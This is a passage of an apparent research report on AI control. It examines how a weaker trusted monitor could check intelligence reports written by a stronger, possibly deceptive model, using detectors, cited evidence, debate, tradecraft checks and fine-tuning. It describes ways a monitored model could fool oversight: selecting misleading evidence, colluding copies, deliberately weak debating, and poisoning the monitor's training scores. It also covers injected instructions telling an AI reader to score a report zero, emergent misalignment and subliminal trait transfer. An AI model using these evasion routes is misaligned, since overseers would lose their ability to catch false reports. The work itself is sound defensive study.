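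An example with invented numbers shows how much such a detector could help. Suppose 12 aircraft normally stand at the airfield and four bombers join them overnight. The detector finds 90% of the aircraft in a radar image and, on average, wrongly counts one other object as an aircraft. Its average count then rises by 3.6, from 11.8 on an ordinary night to 15.4 after the bombers land.

Single counts also vary by chance. If the detector's errors are independent, the variance of its count is 12 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 1 = 2.08 on an ordinary night. The difference between two ordinary nights has a standard deviation of √(2.08 + 2.08), or about 2 aircraft. To keep false alarms at 1%, the monitor can flag only a rise of more than 2.33 standard deviations, or 4.7 aircraft, and the four bombers usually add less than that to the count.

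| Comparison | Rise needed for a flag | Catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One image from tonight with one from last night | 4.7 | 30% |
| One image from tonight with the average of ten earlier images | 3.5 | 52% |
| The average of tonight's three images with the average of ten earlier images | 2.2 | 92% |

Averaging helps because chance errors partly cancel out. But the last row is optimistic, because a bomber half under a shelter may be invisible in all three of tonight's images. The number of aircraft at a real airfield also changes from day to day, so the unit would have to accept more false alarms or a lower catch rate.

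A detector helps only with the task it was built for. An aircraft counter returns the same number if four bombers replace four transport planes, and it ignores fuel trucks. It may also count inflatable decoys. A modulation classifier's label is also close to a guess when the signal is faint.

The unit should run the detector on the original image, because if the monitored model chose the input, it could submit last week's picture. The monitor's detector should also differ from any that the monitored model uses, or one mistake could put the same wrong count in both the report and the check.

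### Making the monitored model show its evidence

The operators can require the monitored model to attach evidence to every claim. The evidence could be the coordinates of an object in an image, a time stamp in a recording or an exact passage from a file. Ordinary software then checks that the file exists, its date fits and the quotation matches word for word. The monitor receives each claim with its evidence.

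In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a senior US government intelligence analyst, proposes similar requirements for AI tools that help human analysts. McMahon also wants these tools to separate facts from descriptions of them. If a surveillance team follows a suspected spy, the tool should report that he drove through stop lights and went the wrong way up a one-way street, not just that he drove "evasively". A monitor with no knowledge of surveillance can check those details against the team's notes, but it would need some expertise to judge whether the driving was evasive.

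The airfield report is an awkward case because there is nothing to cite as evidence of "no change." The unit could instead require the monitored model to list the position of every aircraft in both nights' images. Software would blank out the listed positions and run the aircraft detector on the rest of each image. If the model had left out four bombers, the detector could find them there.

Many honest reports would probably fail this check, because most of the vision-language models that Lai and colleagues tested were very bad at giving positions.

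A report can also be incomplete even when its citations are accurate. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 261 model-written situation reports on five natural disasters with 121 reports by humanitarian organizations. The models worked from social media posts. For the three main disasters, 85–90% of the figures in the models' reports also appeared in the posts, and a manual check confirmed 24 of 25 such matches. A citation check would have passed most of the figures. Yet the models' reports contained only 5–11% of the figures in official reports from the same day, largely because the posts didn't include the rest.

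Those models had no reason to hide anything, but a deceptive model could deliberately produce the same effect by citing only images taken before the bombers landed.

### Two strong models and a judge without the source

The operators could also hold a debate about each report. For the airfield, one strong model would defend "no change", another would argue that something had changed, and the monitor would read the transcript and pick a side. Only the debaters would have all the source material. The method relies on lies being easier to expose than to maintain.

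The main evidence on judges who lack the source comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the 2024 study in which judges answered questions about stories they had not seen. The stories were science fiction, typically 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and each question had two possible answers. The debaters had three rounds and 900 words in total. Software marked each of their quotations as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single model argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

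| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| The full story | 92.5 | 89 or more (estimate) |

Debate closed more than half the gap between model judges who hadn't read the story and those who had. But under the rough conversion from the earlier sections, the model judges' 76% accuracy corresponds to a catch rate of only about 18% at 1% false alarms, and the human judges' 88% to about half. The model judges were also roughly as capable as the debaters and lacked only the story, whereas a trusted monitor would be both less capable and less informed.

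More persuasive models made the judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) links the lower accuracy in consultancy to judges agreeing more often with stronger consultants. The monitored model is in the consultant's position, so its explanations may become more misleading as it improves.

Kenton and colleagues let the models choose which answer to argue for. This is more realistic, since a monitored model chooses what to put in its report. The judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

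Several studies from 2026 let the judge see everything the debaters saw and relied on a difference in ability rather than in access to information. Elasky and colleagues point out that some of debate's earlier success may have come from the debaters finding the relevant passage for the judge, not from better checking. Finding passages would still help a monitor that hasn't read the files. In their own experiments, a single independent critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In the three pairs of models where the critique helped, it reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. An intelligence unit could therefore have a second model critique each report once, which would take much less computation than 200 full debates a day.

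Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the contest with cooperation. Two models that had given different answers to an expert-level question looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and either could change its mind. Judges reached 62% accuracy this way and 49% after a standard debate. The judge's accuracy is approximately:

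P(both models end up right) + P(they still disagree) × q

Here q is the judge's chance of picking the right side in a remaining disagreement. If the two models nearly always agree in the end, q hardly matters, so a weak judge does almost as well as a strong one.

This is a drawback for a trusted monitor, because the method moves the decision from the judge to the strong models, which the operators don't trust. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest, and acknowledge that both their method and debate are vulnerable if one isn't. Two copies of a deceptive model could agree on "no change", and in a debate the copy arguing for a change could argue badly on purpose.

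In the airfield case, software also couldn't verify a debater's claims about a radar image the way it can verify quotations from a story. A model assigned to argue that something changed will do so even on nights when nothing did. In the story experiment each side was right half the time, but most intelligence reports are presumably sound, so even if false arguments won only occasionally, they would produce many needless flags.

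### Checks that need little domain knowledge

Some faults in a report are visible in its wording, and a monitor can find them without understanding radar. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, has written rules that cover many of them. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) lists nine standards of tradecraft, and a language model could plausibly check at least three things they require:

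- **Internal consistency.** A report that counts 12 aircraft in its summary and 16 in its table contradicts itself.
- **Sourcing.** A report should identify its sources and describe their quality, including their age and the possibility of enemy deception.
- **Confidence language.** "Likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. A sentence may not combine a confidence level with a likelihood, so "we have high confidence that a launch is likely" breaks the rules.

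ODNI has also standardized how agencies cite open-source and commercial information, including AI services, according to Federal News Network. Uniform citations should make the sourcing check easier to automate.

Intelligence agencies are interested in using models this way, but there is little evidence of how well it works. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing, asks how to verify that model-written summaries meet the standards, given that models may invent sources and produce different outputs from identical inputs. It reports no test. The CIA plans to have AI "coworkers" compare analysts' drafts with tradecraft standards, according to its deputy director in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), but these would help people edit rather than check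 another model. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, found that most papers in its field stop at producing a report, short of verified intelligence.

People find the standards hard to apply consistently. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a slightly simplified version of the official rating scale. The raters had humanities backgrounds and experience marking essays, and they trained on sample reports first. Agreement between individual raters was poor, but the average scores of groups were reliable. *Better Together* recommends at least three raters per report.

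Three copies of one monitor wouldn't be as useful as three different monitors, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes. Letting the copies discuss the report could make their answers worse. When Carro and colleagues had panels of identical models deliberate, minorities that started with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities that started with the wrong answer corrected it. With panels of different models, the pattern reversed.

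Confidence levels are also hard to check because the directive never defined them and agencies use them inconsistently, according to the National Intelligence University. A monitor can confirm that a report contains the words "high confidence" but has no common definition for judging whether they are used correctly.

A report can also meet the formal requirements and still be false. Kumar scored the disaster reports on 15 kinds of information that professional reports usually contain. For one cyclone, one of four model judges gave the best set of model-written reports 0.827 out of 1 and the human reports 0.821. The other three judges scored the human reports higher, but the checklist is still a weak test if a judge using it can rate the two about equally when the model-written reports leave out most of the official figures.

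A report of "no change" can pass these checks especially easily. Under the directive, a daily report should mention any change in its judgments, but it need not confirm that they match the previous edition's if nothing has changed. Marcoci and colleagues left the standard on explaining changes out of their experiment because applying it requires knowledge of earlier analysis. Checks of wording are easy to run and will catch careless work, but a capable model trying to hide the bombers could easily write a consistent, properly sourced report.

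### Unchanged weights and selected evidence

All these methods leave the monitor model unchanged, so operators don't have to repeat their tests of its ability to deceive, as they would if they retrained it. They can also remove a faulty file or replace a detector within a day, and keep a record of exactly what the monitor received for each report.

However, the operators ran those tests without a file library or detectors attached. Retrieved text can contain instructions. For example, the people running the airfield might broadcast a message telling any AI model that reads the transcript to give the report a score of zero, and an honest but weak monitor might comply. The operators should therefore repeat the tests with the library and detectors attached.

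A bigger concern is who selects the evidence. In the story experiment, the lone consultant raised model judges' accuracy only from 48% to 54%, despite using the same quotation checker as the debaters. Accuracy reached 76% when an opponent could select quotations for the other side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Genuine quotations therefore seem to protect a model judge very little if the suspected model picks all of them.

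The unit's own software can pick some of the evidence instead, for example by showing the monitor random squares of the image regardless of what the report cites. But a 3 km by 1 km airfield contains 300 100-metre squares. If the four bombers occupy two of them, ten random squares have only about a 7% chance of including a bomber. A detector that scans the whole image is a much better use of the same data.

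A monitor that can't read radar images can't use them as evidence, however well they are chosen, and retrieving descriptions of what bombers look like on radar may not help. A specialist detector can describe an image in words without relying on an untrusted model, but only for the objects it has learned to find. For anything else, the unit depends on its analysts, who can do ten reviews a day.

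## Government fine-tuning and how much of the gap it closes

An intelligence unit can fine-tune its monitor (train it further on a smaller, specialized dataset) to understand radar images and military jargon without outside help. The operators would then have to repeat their honesty tests, but the monitor would have the new knowledge for every report, even when a document search would have found the wrong file.

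The public evidence on how much this helps comes mostly from unclassified manuals and radar images of vehicles. None of it tests monitoring directly.

### How SALUTE trained a military model

The most complete public example is SALUTE, by Park and colleagues at two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, which provided nearly all the funding. They started with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it in three stages.

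1. Continued pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token of military text. After "find, fix, track, target, engage and", for example, it should predict "assess", the last step of a US targeting process. Park and colleagues collected 8,119 public US military and government documents, removed duplicates and dropped the 15% of passages that a quality filter rated lowest. They trained on the remaining 107 million tokens, plus 10 million tokens of ordinary web text to help the model keep its general abilities.
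2. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer questions, such as "What are the six steps of dynamic targeting?" A larger Qwen model wrote 255,000 questions and answers based on the manuals and ten years of military news. Park and colleagues mixed these with 939,000 general examples in a first round and 100,000 in a second.
3. Preference training gives the model two answers to the same question and teaches it to favour the better one. In 19,000 military pairs, the worse answer was fluent but had a deliberate flaw, such as a missing condition or an unsupported claim. Another 273,000 pairs covered general subjects.

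The third stage used a method called direct preference optimization, which tries to increase this margin for each pair:

margin = 0.1 × [ln(new ÷ old probability of the better answer) − ln(new ÷ old probability of the worse answer)]

The old probabilities come from the model before this stage. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the margin rises from 0 to about 0.14. Comparing new probabilities with old ones discourages the model from drifting too far from what it learned earlier.

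The three stages took about 73 hours in total on two or three high-end processors. A government could easily afford that, so the harder part would be assembling good training data and testing the result.

### Share of the gap closed

Park and colleagues tested the model on 973 four-option multiple-choice questions and 2,638 open-ended questions, all based on passages they had kept out of training. Another model graded the open-ended answers, and the scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

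A gain of 14 points is hard to interpret without knowing how far behind the weak model was to begin with. A more useful measure is:

share of gap closed = (tuned − base) ÷ (strong − base)

"Base" and "tuned" are the weak model's scores before and after training, and "strong" is the score of a stronger model, in this case GPT-5. On the multiple-choice questions, training closed (86.02 − 72.04) ÷ (92.18 − 72.04), or 69%, of the gap.

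| Model | Multiple choice | Share of gap closed | Open-ended | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.04 | 0% | 56.02 | 0% |
| After continued pretraining | 78.52 | 32% | 60.68 | 29% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 85.09 | 65% | 63.49 | 46% |
| After preference training | 86.02 | 69% | 64.51 | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 92.18 | 100% | 72.29 | 100% |

Continued pretraining mattered less than it appears to in the table. When Park and colleagues skipped that stage and ran the other two, the model still scored 84.58 on multiple choice, which closes 62% of the gap. The stages apparently teach much of the same material. The last stage added less than one point on multiple choice, or about nine questions, which could be chance.

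Most operators also wouldn't start with the base model, because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions. The ordinary chat version of Qwen3-8B scored 77.28 on multiple choice and 55.21 on open-ended questions. Measured from those scores, the tuned model closed 59% of the gap on multiple choice and 54% on open-ended questions.

Two features of the test bias these shares in opposite directions. GPT-5 filtered the questions, keeping 973 of about 8,100 multiple-choice candidates. It discarded questions if it rated the official answer as doubtful, which probably raised its own score and made the gap look wider. The same software wrote the training and test questions, so the tuned model had trained on questions of the same style. A small human check suggests that the improvement is real. Two people with defence experience marked 100 open-ended answers from each of three models, and gave the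 tuned model 62.8 and the chat version 55.4.

GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. If the monitored model scored 96 on the multiple-choice questions, the same training would close only 58% of the gap.

The shares look less impressive when converted to catch rates. By the rough conversion for questions with four options, the base model would catch about 22% of false claims at a 1% false-alarm rate, the tuned model 45% and GPT-5 62%. Training would double the catch rate, but the tuned model would still miss more than half of the false claims. These claims concern public manuals and news, which the model had a fair chance to learn about.

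Park and colleagues also compared training with retrieval. Giving the chat version three retrieved passages for each question raised its multiple-choice score from 77.28 to 80.88, well short of the tuned model's 86.02. To keep the test fair, they had removed the passages the questions came from. An intelligence unit would keep the relevant files in its library, so retrieval might help it more. The comparison doesn't include the tuned model with retrieval, which would be the natural choice for a monitor.

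The training did little harm to general ability, largely because of the general examples. When Park and colleagues left those out of supervised fine-tuning, the model averaged 56.0 on general tests instead of 61.7. The final model averaged 64.7, slightly above the chat version's 63.5. But it followed detailed instructions correctly only 71% of the time, versus 76% for the chat version. That could matter for a monitor, which has to follow instructions about what to look for and how to score it.

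### EdgeRunner 20B and the claim of parity

In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that their small model matches GPT-5 on military tasks. They all work for EdgeRunner AI, a US company that sells software for running models locally. The company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 1.6 million questions and answers that other models had written from military documents and websites. The resulting model can run on a good laptop without a network connection, which would suit a monitor in a secure facility.

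The company compared the two models on four tests of its own, at three settings for how long each model reasons before answering. The table gives the results at the middle setting.

| Test | Questions | EdgeRunner's errors compared with GPT-5's | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | 27% fewer | Tie |
| Combat medicine | 446 | 32% more | Tie |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more | Tie |
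| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | Win |

Across 12 comparisons, EdgeRunner had three wins, two losses and seven ties, where a tie means the difference was not statistically significant. On the cyber test, two equally good models would differ by at least as much as these two did about 42% of the time by chance. The models may still differ in ability, because a test with only 142 questions is too small to tell a real difference of this size from luck.

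If GPT-5 got 10% of the cyber questions wrong, for example, EdgeRunner would get about 14% wrong. (The company doesn't publish GPT-5's actual error rate.) If those were error rates on yes-or-no questions, they would correspond to catch rates of 59% and 44% at a 1% false alarm rate. Two models could therefore tie on this test even though one would be a much better monitor. To demonstrate parity, the company would have to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and then show that the data rule out a larger one.

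The general knowledge test is large enough to support a claim of near parity on its own questions. But the company produced those questions with a version of the same software that wrote the training data, and three Army officers then checked them. The company removed near-duplicates of the training questions, which is a weaker safeguard than keeping the source passages out of training, as Park and colleagues did. At the middle setting, EdgeRunner's largest relative deficit was on the cyber test, which a former Army cyber expert wrote from scratch without AI help.

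Outsiders can't easily check any of this because the company keeps its tests hidden, citing national security, although members of the US military and civil servants can ask to audit them. The main results also leave out the untuned gpt-oss-20b's scores on the military tests, so readers can't calculate how much of the gap fine-tuning closed. The original model may already have been close to GPT-5, in which case fine-tuning made little difference.

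The paper shows how easily fine-tuning can go wrong. In one series of runs, the company multiplied the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of examples changes the weights, by ten and kept the other settings the same. The resulting model made more than four times as many errors on the combat arms test. A government team with little experience could end up with a worse monitor than it started with, and would need a good test to notice.

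### Retraining on radar images

Training on text won't help a monitor detect four bombers in a radar image. The best public evidence on radar imagery comes from *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), a US Air Force Research Laboratory study. It tested open vision models, which turn an image into a list of numbers rather than text. Such a model could serve as a specialist detector or as the image-processing part of a vision-language monitor.

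Inkawhich retrained the model DINOv2 on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images, training it to produce similar numbers for different crops and rotations of the same image. To identify a vehicle in a new image, a simple program found the labelled image with the most similar numbers and copied its label.

The original DINOv2, trained on web photographs, averaged 29.5% across ten vehicle-recognition tasks. Retraining raised the average to 61.6%. When Inkawhich added 68,000 unlabelled images from the training portion of one of the benchmarks, it rose to 79.6%. The model had then seen many images from the same collection as the test images, though not the test images themselves.

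A bigger general model was a poor substitute for radar data. The largest in the study had 78 times as many parameters as this DINOv2 and averaged only 34.4%. Training on satellite photographs didn't help either. A model trained on about 500 million of them averaged 25.6%, compared with 30.8% for the same type of model trained on web images. Inkawhich suspects that models learn about whole scenes from satellite photographs, whereas these tasks depend on individual objects.

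Labelled images can make up for much of a model's lack of earlier training on radar images. When Inkawhich used them to train a small set of extra weights, the original DINOv2 reached 71.7% and the version retrained on 110,000 radar images reached 73.5%. But the retrained version was about 7 points ahead on one task with only ten labelled images per vehicle. An intelligence unit would often have that few labelled images of a new type of target.

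This is encouraging, because military archives presumably hold far more radar images than people have had time to label. But seven of the ten tasks use mostly civilian vehicles, such as cars and tractors, and none involves detecting what changed between two images. The results show that retraining can close much of the domain gap in recognizing vehicles, but not that a monitor could find aircraft missing from a report.

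### From naming vehicles to checking reports

An experiment with a vision-language model gives reason to doubt that such gains carry over to monitoring. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 7 billion parameters on 3,112 radar images. The images, from a 1990s US military collection called MSTAR, showed ten kinds of vehicle and one geometric test object.

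The best saved version of the model identified 98.16% of the test images, and the average over five saved versions was 95.76%. The average is the fairer figure because the researchers used the test images to pick the best version. The test was also fairly easy, since the radar looked down at nearly the same angle in the training images (17°) and the test images (15°). The last saved version sometimes invented vehicles, such as a "D-72", apparently by mixing the names of a bulldozer and a tank.

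In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model to write captions such as "T-72, a tracked medium main battle tank". It averaged 97.66% over three runs. But when they asked whether a vehicle was wheeled or tracked, the model almost always replied with a caption. The caption often contained the answer, but the model had largely stopped responding to the question. The researchers think this happened because the captions were too uniform, and more varied training questions might well prevent it.

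A monitor that failed in the same way would be useless. If operators asked how likely it was that a report had left out a tank, it might reply "T-72" instead of giving a score, even though it would still get 98% on the task benchmark.

The model may also have learned the wrong clues. Most of its errors involved two vehicles whose images came from a different site and had gone through a different conversion program. Ramirez and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognize traces of image compression. A monitor that relied on such traces could do well in tests and fail when the unit changed its software.

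There are also reasons to expect some benefit from fine-tuning, though its size is unknown. In the study where 15 models checked one another's answers, the better problem-solvers were generally better checkers. SALUTE's multiple-choice questions are fairly close to checking, since the model has to recognize the right answer among plausible wrong ones. So general knowledge of abbreviations and procedures will probably carry over better than a narrow skill such as naming eleven objects.

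Park and colleagues' preference training data could be used for a more direct test. It contains 19,000 pairs of good and subtly flawed answers, and some of the flawed ones leave out something important, as the false airfield report leaves out the bombers. They used the pairs to improve the model's own answers, but someone could show a model one answer at a time and ask whether it is flawed. Running this test before and after fine-tuning would show whether the model had become a better checker. An intelligence unit could do the same with planted false reports.

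Even then, the operators should keep some of the monitor's training data separate from the monitored model's. If both models learn from the same files and one file mislabels a bomber as a transport plane, both may repeat the mistake, and the monitor would approve the false report with more confidence than before.

### The plan to train on classified data

The Pentagon's plan to let companies train models on classified data could, at least in principle, teach a monitor things that public manuals can't, such as what trucks beside the north shelter meant before the last three launches. Under the plan, as The Decoder describes it, a company would place a copy of its model in an accredited data centre and train it on classified material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and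 with the right clearance. Before using classified data, the Pentagon would test how well the models performed with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that the models would be separate versions for military use. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* repeats the warning that the approach presents "unique security risks". These accounts rely on a single *MIT Technology Review* report from March 2026, which cites an unnamed defence official, so the details may have changed.

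It is unclear whether this training has begun. The unclassified GenAI.mil has since added customized versions of ChatGPT and Grok, but TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* describes uses such as office work and supply-chain management. Vincent wrote in September of "military-tuned" frontier models, which could mean anything from new instructions to full retraining. Tuning may not add military knowledge. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", which is a change in behaviour rather than knowledge.

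The plan could also make monitoring harder, because it concerns models from companies such as OpenAI and xAI, which are the ones an intelligence unit would want to monitor. In the invented airfield example, the monitor trailed by 30 points on radar images. If classified training taught the monitored model what the trucks meant and raised its score by 10 points, and nobody retrained the monitor, the gap would grow to 40 points.

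A unit could avoid this by making the monitor part of the same programme and training it whenever the monitored model is trained. The monitor is smaller, so training it would take less computing than training the monitored model. But the risk of leaks between compartments would apply to both models.

### When sensors, codes and operations change

A fine-tuned monitor learns from past data, and Inkawhich's results show that this knowledge can quickly lose its value when conditions change. The table gives the accuracy of each version of DINOv2 at distinguishing 40 vehicle types, where random guessing would score 2.5%.

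| Test images, compared with the labelled examples | Web photographs only | Plus 110,000 radar images | Plus 68,000 more from the benchmark's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions | 39 | 84 | 97 |
| Different frequency band | 31 | 77 | 93 |
| Vehicles seen from other directions | 14 | 31 | 60 |
| Radar looking down more steeply | 12 | 27 | 58 |
| More cluttered background | 6 | 21 | 45 |

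Changing the frequency band lowered scores only a little, but a cluttered background reduced the first retrained model's score from 84% to 21%. Some of that drop may be due to differences between the sets of labelled examples. The scores in the last column are probably too optimistic for a new situation, because the model had already seen unlabelled images from that collection. Results for an airfield full of vehicles, shelters and equipment are likely to be closer to the bottom row than to the top one.

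Retraining more of a model's weights can make it perform worse under unfamiliar conditions. Inkawhich compared two ways of adapting the best model with labelled images. On vehicles seen from new directions, the model scored 66% when a small set of extra weights was trained and 44% when all its weights were retrained. The two methods did equally well when conditions stayed the same, so a test under familiar conditions would not have revealed the difference.

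Codes can change overnight. If last month "the guests have arrived" meant a landing and now it means a fuel delivery, a monitor that learned the old meaning may do worse than one that never learned it, because it will judge the report with misplaced confidence. Retraining may not fix this, since Davidson and colleagues found that retrained models still accepted outdated facts.

SALUTE's 73 hours of training would also be too slow for a change that happened last night, even without counting the time operators need to repeat their tests. It makes more sense to use fine-tuning for knowledge that lasts for years, such as how aircraft look on radar or what AOB stands for, and to supply this week's code words and unit locations through retrieval. The operators would then retrain only when something lasting changed, such as when a new satellite arrived with a different radar. Until they had enough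 of its images to retrain on, they should treat the monitor's scores on those images as unreliable and send more of the reports based on them to analysts.

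## What fine-tuning does to trust in the monitor

If the unit retrains its monitor on a new satellite's radar images, the monitor is no longer the model the operators tested. They trusted the old model because it scored reports honestly in tests, and because it was so bad at recognizing tests and hiding its plans that they judged it too weak to deceive them for long.

Retraining immediately undermines the first ground for trust, the monitor's test results, because they describe the weights before training. The second ground, that the monitor is bad at scheming, should hold up better, since a few days of training on radar images probably won't change that. But a monitor that is bad at scheming can still give bad scores if it learned them from its training data.

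The evidence comes from chatbots and small experimental models. None of the studies below retrained a monitor of intelligence reports.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure answers to about 6,000 coding requests. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they trained GPT-4o on correct answers, obviously wrong answers or subtly wrong ones. All the wrong sets caused broad misbehaviour and none of the correct ones did. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more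 misbehaviour than obviously wrong ones, and reviewers are more likely to miss them.

A trusted monitor would be much smaller than GPT-4o, and smaller models seem less susceptible to the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study's headline rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen after the fact, and that the rate on its 48 planned questions was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what to do after a betrayal. Only two of the 12 models were consistently worse after training on insecure code. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and the smallest models barely changed.

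This is encouraging for a monitor with 8 billion parameters, but it may not apply to military data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models got worse. They think this happened because medical advice is closer in subject to the test sentences, many of which concern harm and safety. Military reports are probably also closer to those subjects than code is. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also found that 27–35% of answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned after narrow training on medicine, finance and sports.

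An intelligence unit's archive will contain mistakes, so its monitor may be trained on some bad advice even if nobody intends it. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers to find out how many mistakes in the training data lead to misbehaviour. Misbehaviour appeared in their tests once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. A well-kept archive should be far below that. However, a pattern of internal activity that they had linked to malicious characters became stronger when only 5% of the answers were wrong, while the behaviour tests still showed 0% misbehaviour. A monitor could therefore pass the tests after training had already started to change it for the worse.

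Correct training data isn't a complete safeguard either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from an online forum. Both the most popular and the most unpopular answers led to broad misbehaviour, though the effect was worse with the unpopular ones. One possible reason is that any further training can overwrite some of a model's earlier safety training.

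For a monitor, the closest equivalent of bad advice is probably a wrong score. The monitor learns the correct answer if a false "no change" report in the training data has a high suspicion score, but it learns to approve the report if the score is only 5. The unit should therefore check the scores in its training data even more carefully than the reports.

Stopping the training early can help. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a version of each model every few steps. In five of the seven runs where insecure code caused broad misbehaviour, they found an earlier version that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misbehaviour. They found no such version in the runs that used medical advice. Repair is sometimes possible too. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misbehaviour from one model with about 120 examples of secure code, though some kinds of bad behaviour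 didn't fully return to their original level.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Good training data is expensive, so a unit may be tempted to have the monitored model write some of it. Park and colleagues, for example, used a larger model to write most of SALUTE's military questions and answers. The practice is risky if the monitored model has a hidden trait, because a second model can pick up the trait from data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They found that it could pass on misalignment as well as harmless preferences.

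Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment in four steps.

1. They told a model that it loved a particular animal, actor or politician.
2. The model continued lists of random numbers, and software removed anything that wasn't a properly formatted list.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these lists.
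4. They asked the copy for its favourite and compared its answers with those of another copy, which had trained on numbers from a model with no assigned favourite.

In one case, a 7B Qwen model gave Donald Trump's name in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the other copy. Checking the training data would probably not have exposed the trait. A simple classifier trained to distinguish a panda-loving model's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

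The effect is uneven. An 8B Mistral model hardly changed, and the Qwen model became less likely to name some of the animals. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new tasks it tested. It also proposes a method of blocking the transfer and reports that this doesn't harm performance on the task.

The risk is much greater when both models have the same base. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small models on number lists and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison model. The table gives the share that did and the typical increase in preference among those that did.

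| Relation between the two models | Share above every comparison model | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows come from Pythia models, most of which have 160 million parameters, far too few for a useful monitor. The risk may be close to zero between larger models from different families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three preferences failed to transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. If the unit must use model-written training data, it can avoid most of this risk by getting the data from a model with a different base from the monitor's.

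Whether hidden traits spread may also depend on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that preferences passed between models when training changed only a small set of extra weights, a method called LoRA, but not when it changed all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer after retraining all the weights, but in a 160-million-parameter model. Nief and colleagues' main models had 4 and 7 billion parameters, so their result is probably the better guide for a monitor. However, Inkawhich found that training a small set of extra weights worked better for recognizing vehicles in radar images taken from new directions. The best method for radar could therefore also make hidden traits more likely to spread.

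Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often disappeared when they changed the model's standing instructions. One Qwen model named the wolf 50% of the time with the instructions from its training, but only 13% of the time without them. The operators should therefore test a retrained monitor with the exact instructions it will have in daily use, because a test with different wording could miss a trait that affects every real report.

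The monitored model might also influence the monitor by labelling its training data. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, a model with a preference passed it to a model in training just by rating text that the second model had written. Those ratings included a probability for every possible next token, which is far more information than a suspicion score from 0 to 100, so the experiment doesn't show that such scores could pass on a trait. But a deceptive model could more simply give low scores to false radar reports, which would teach the monitor to approve them, so human analysts should set the scores.

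### Planted documents

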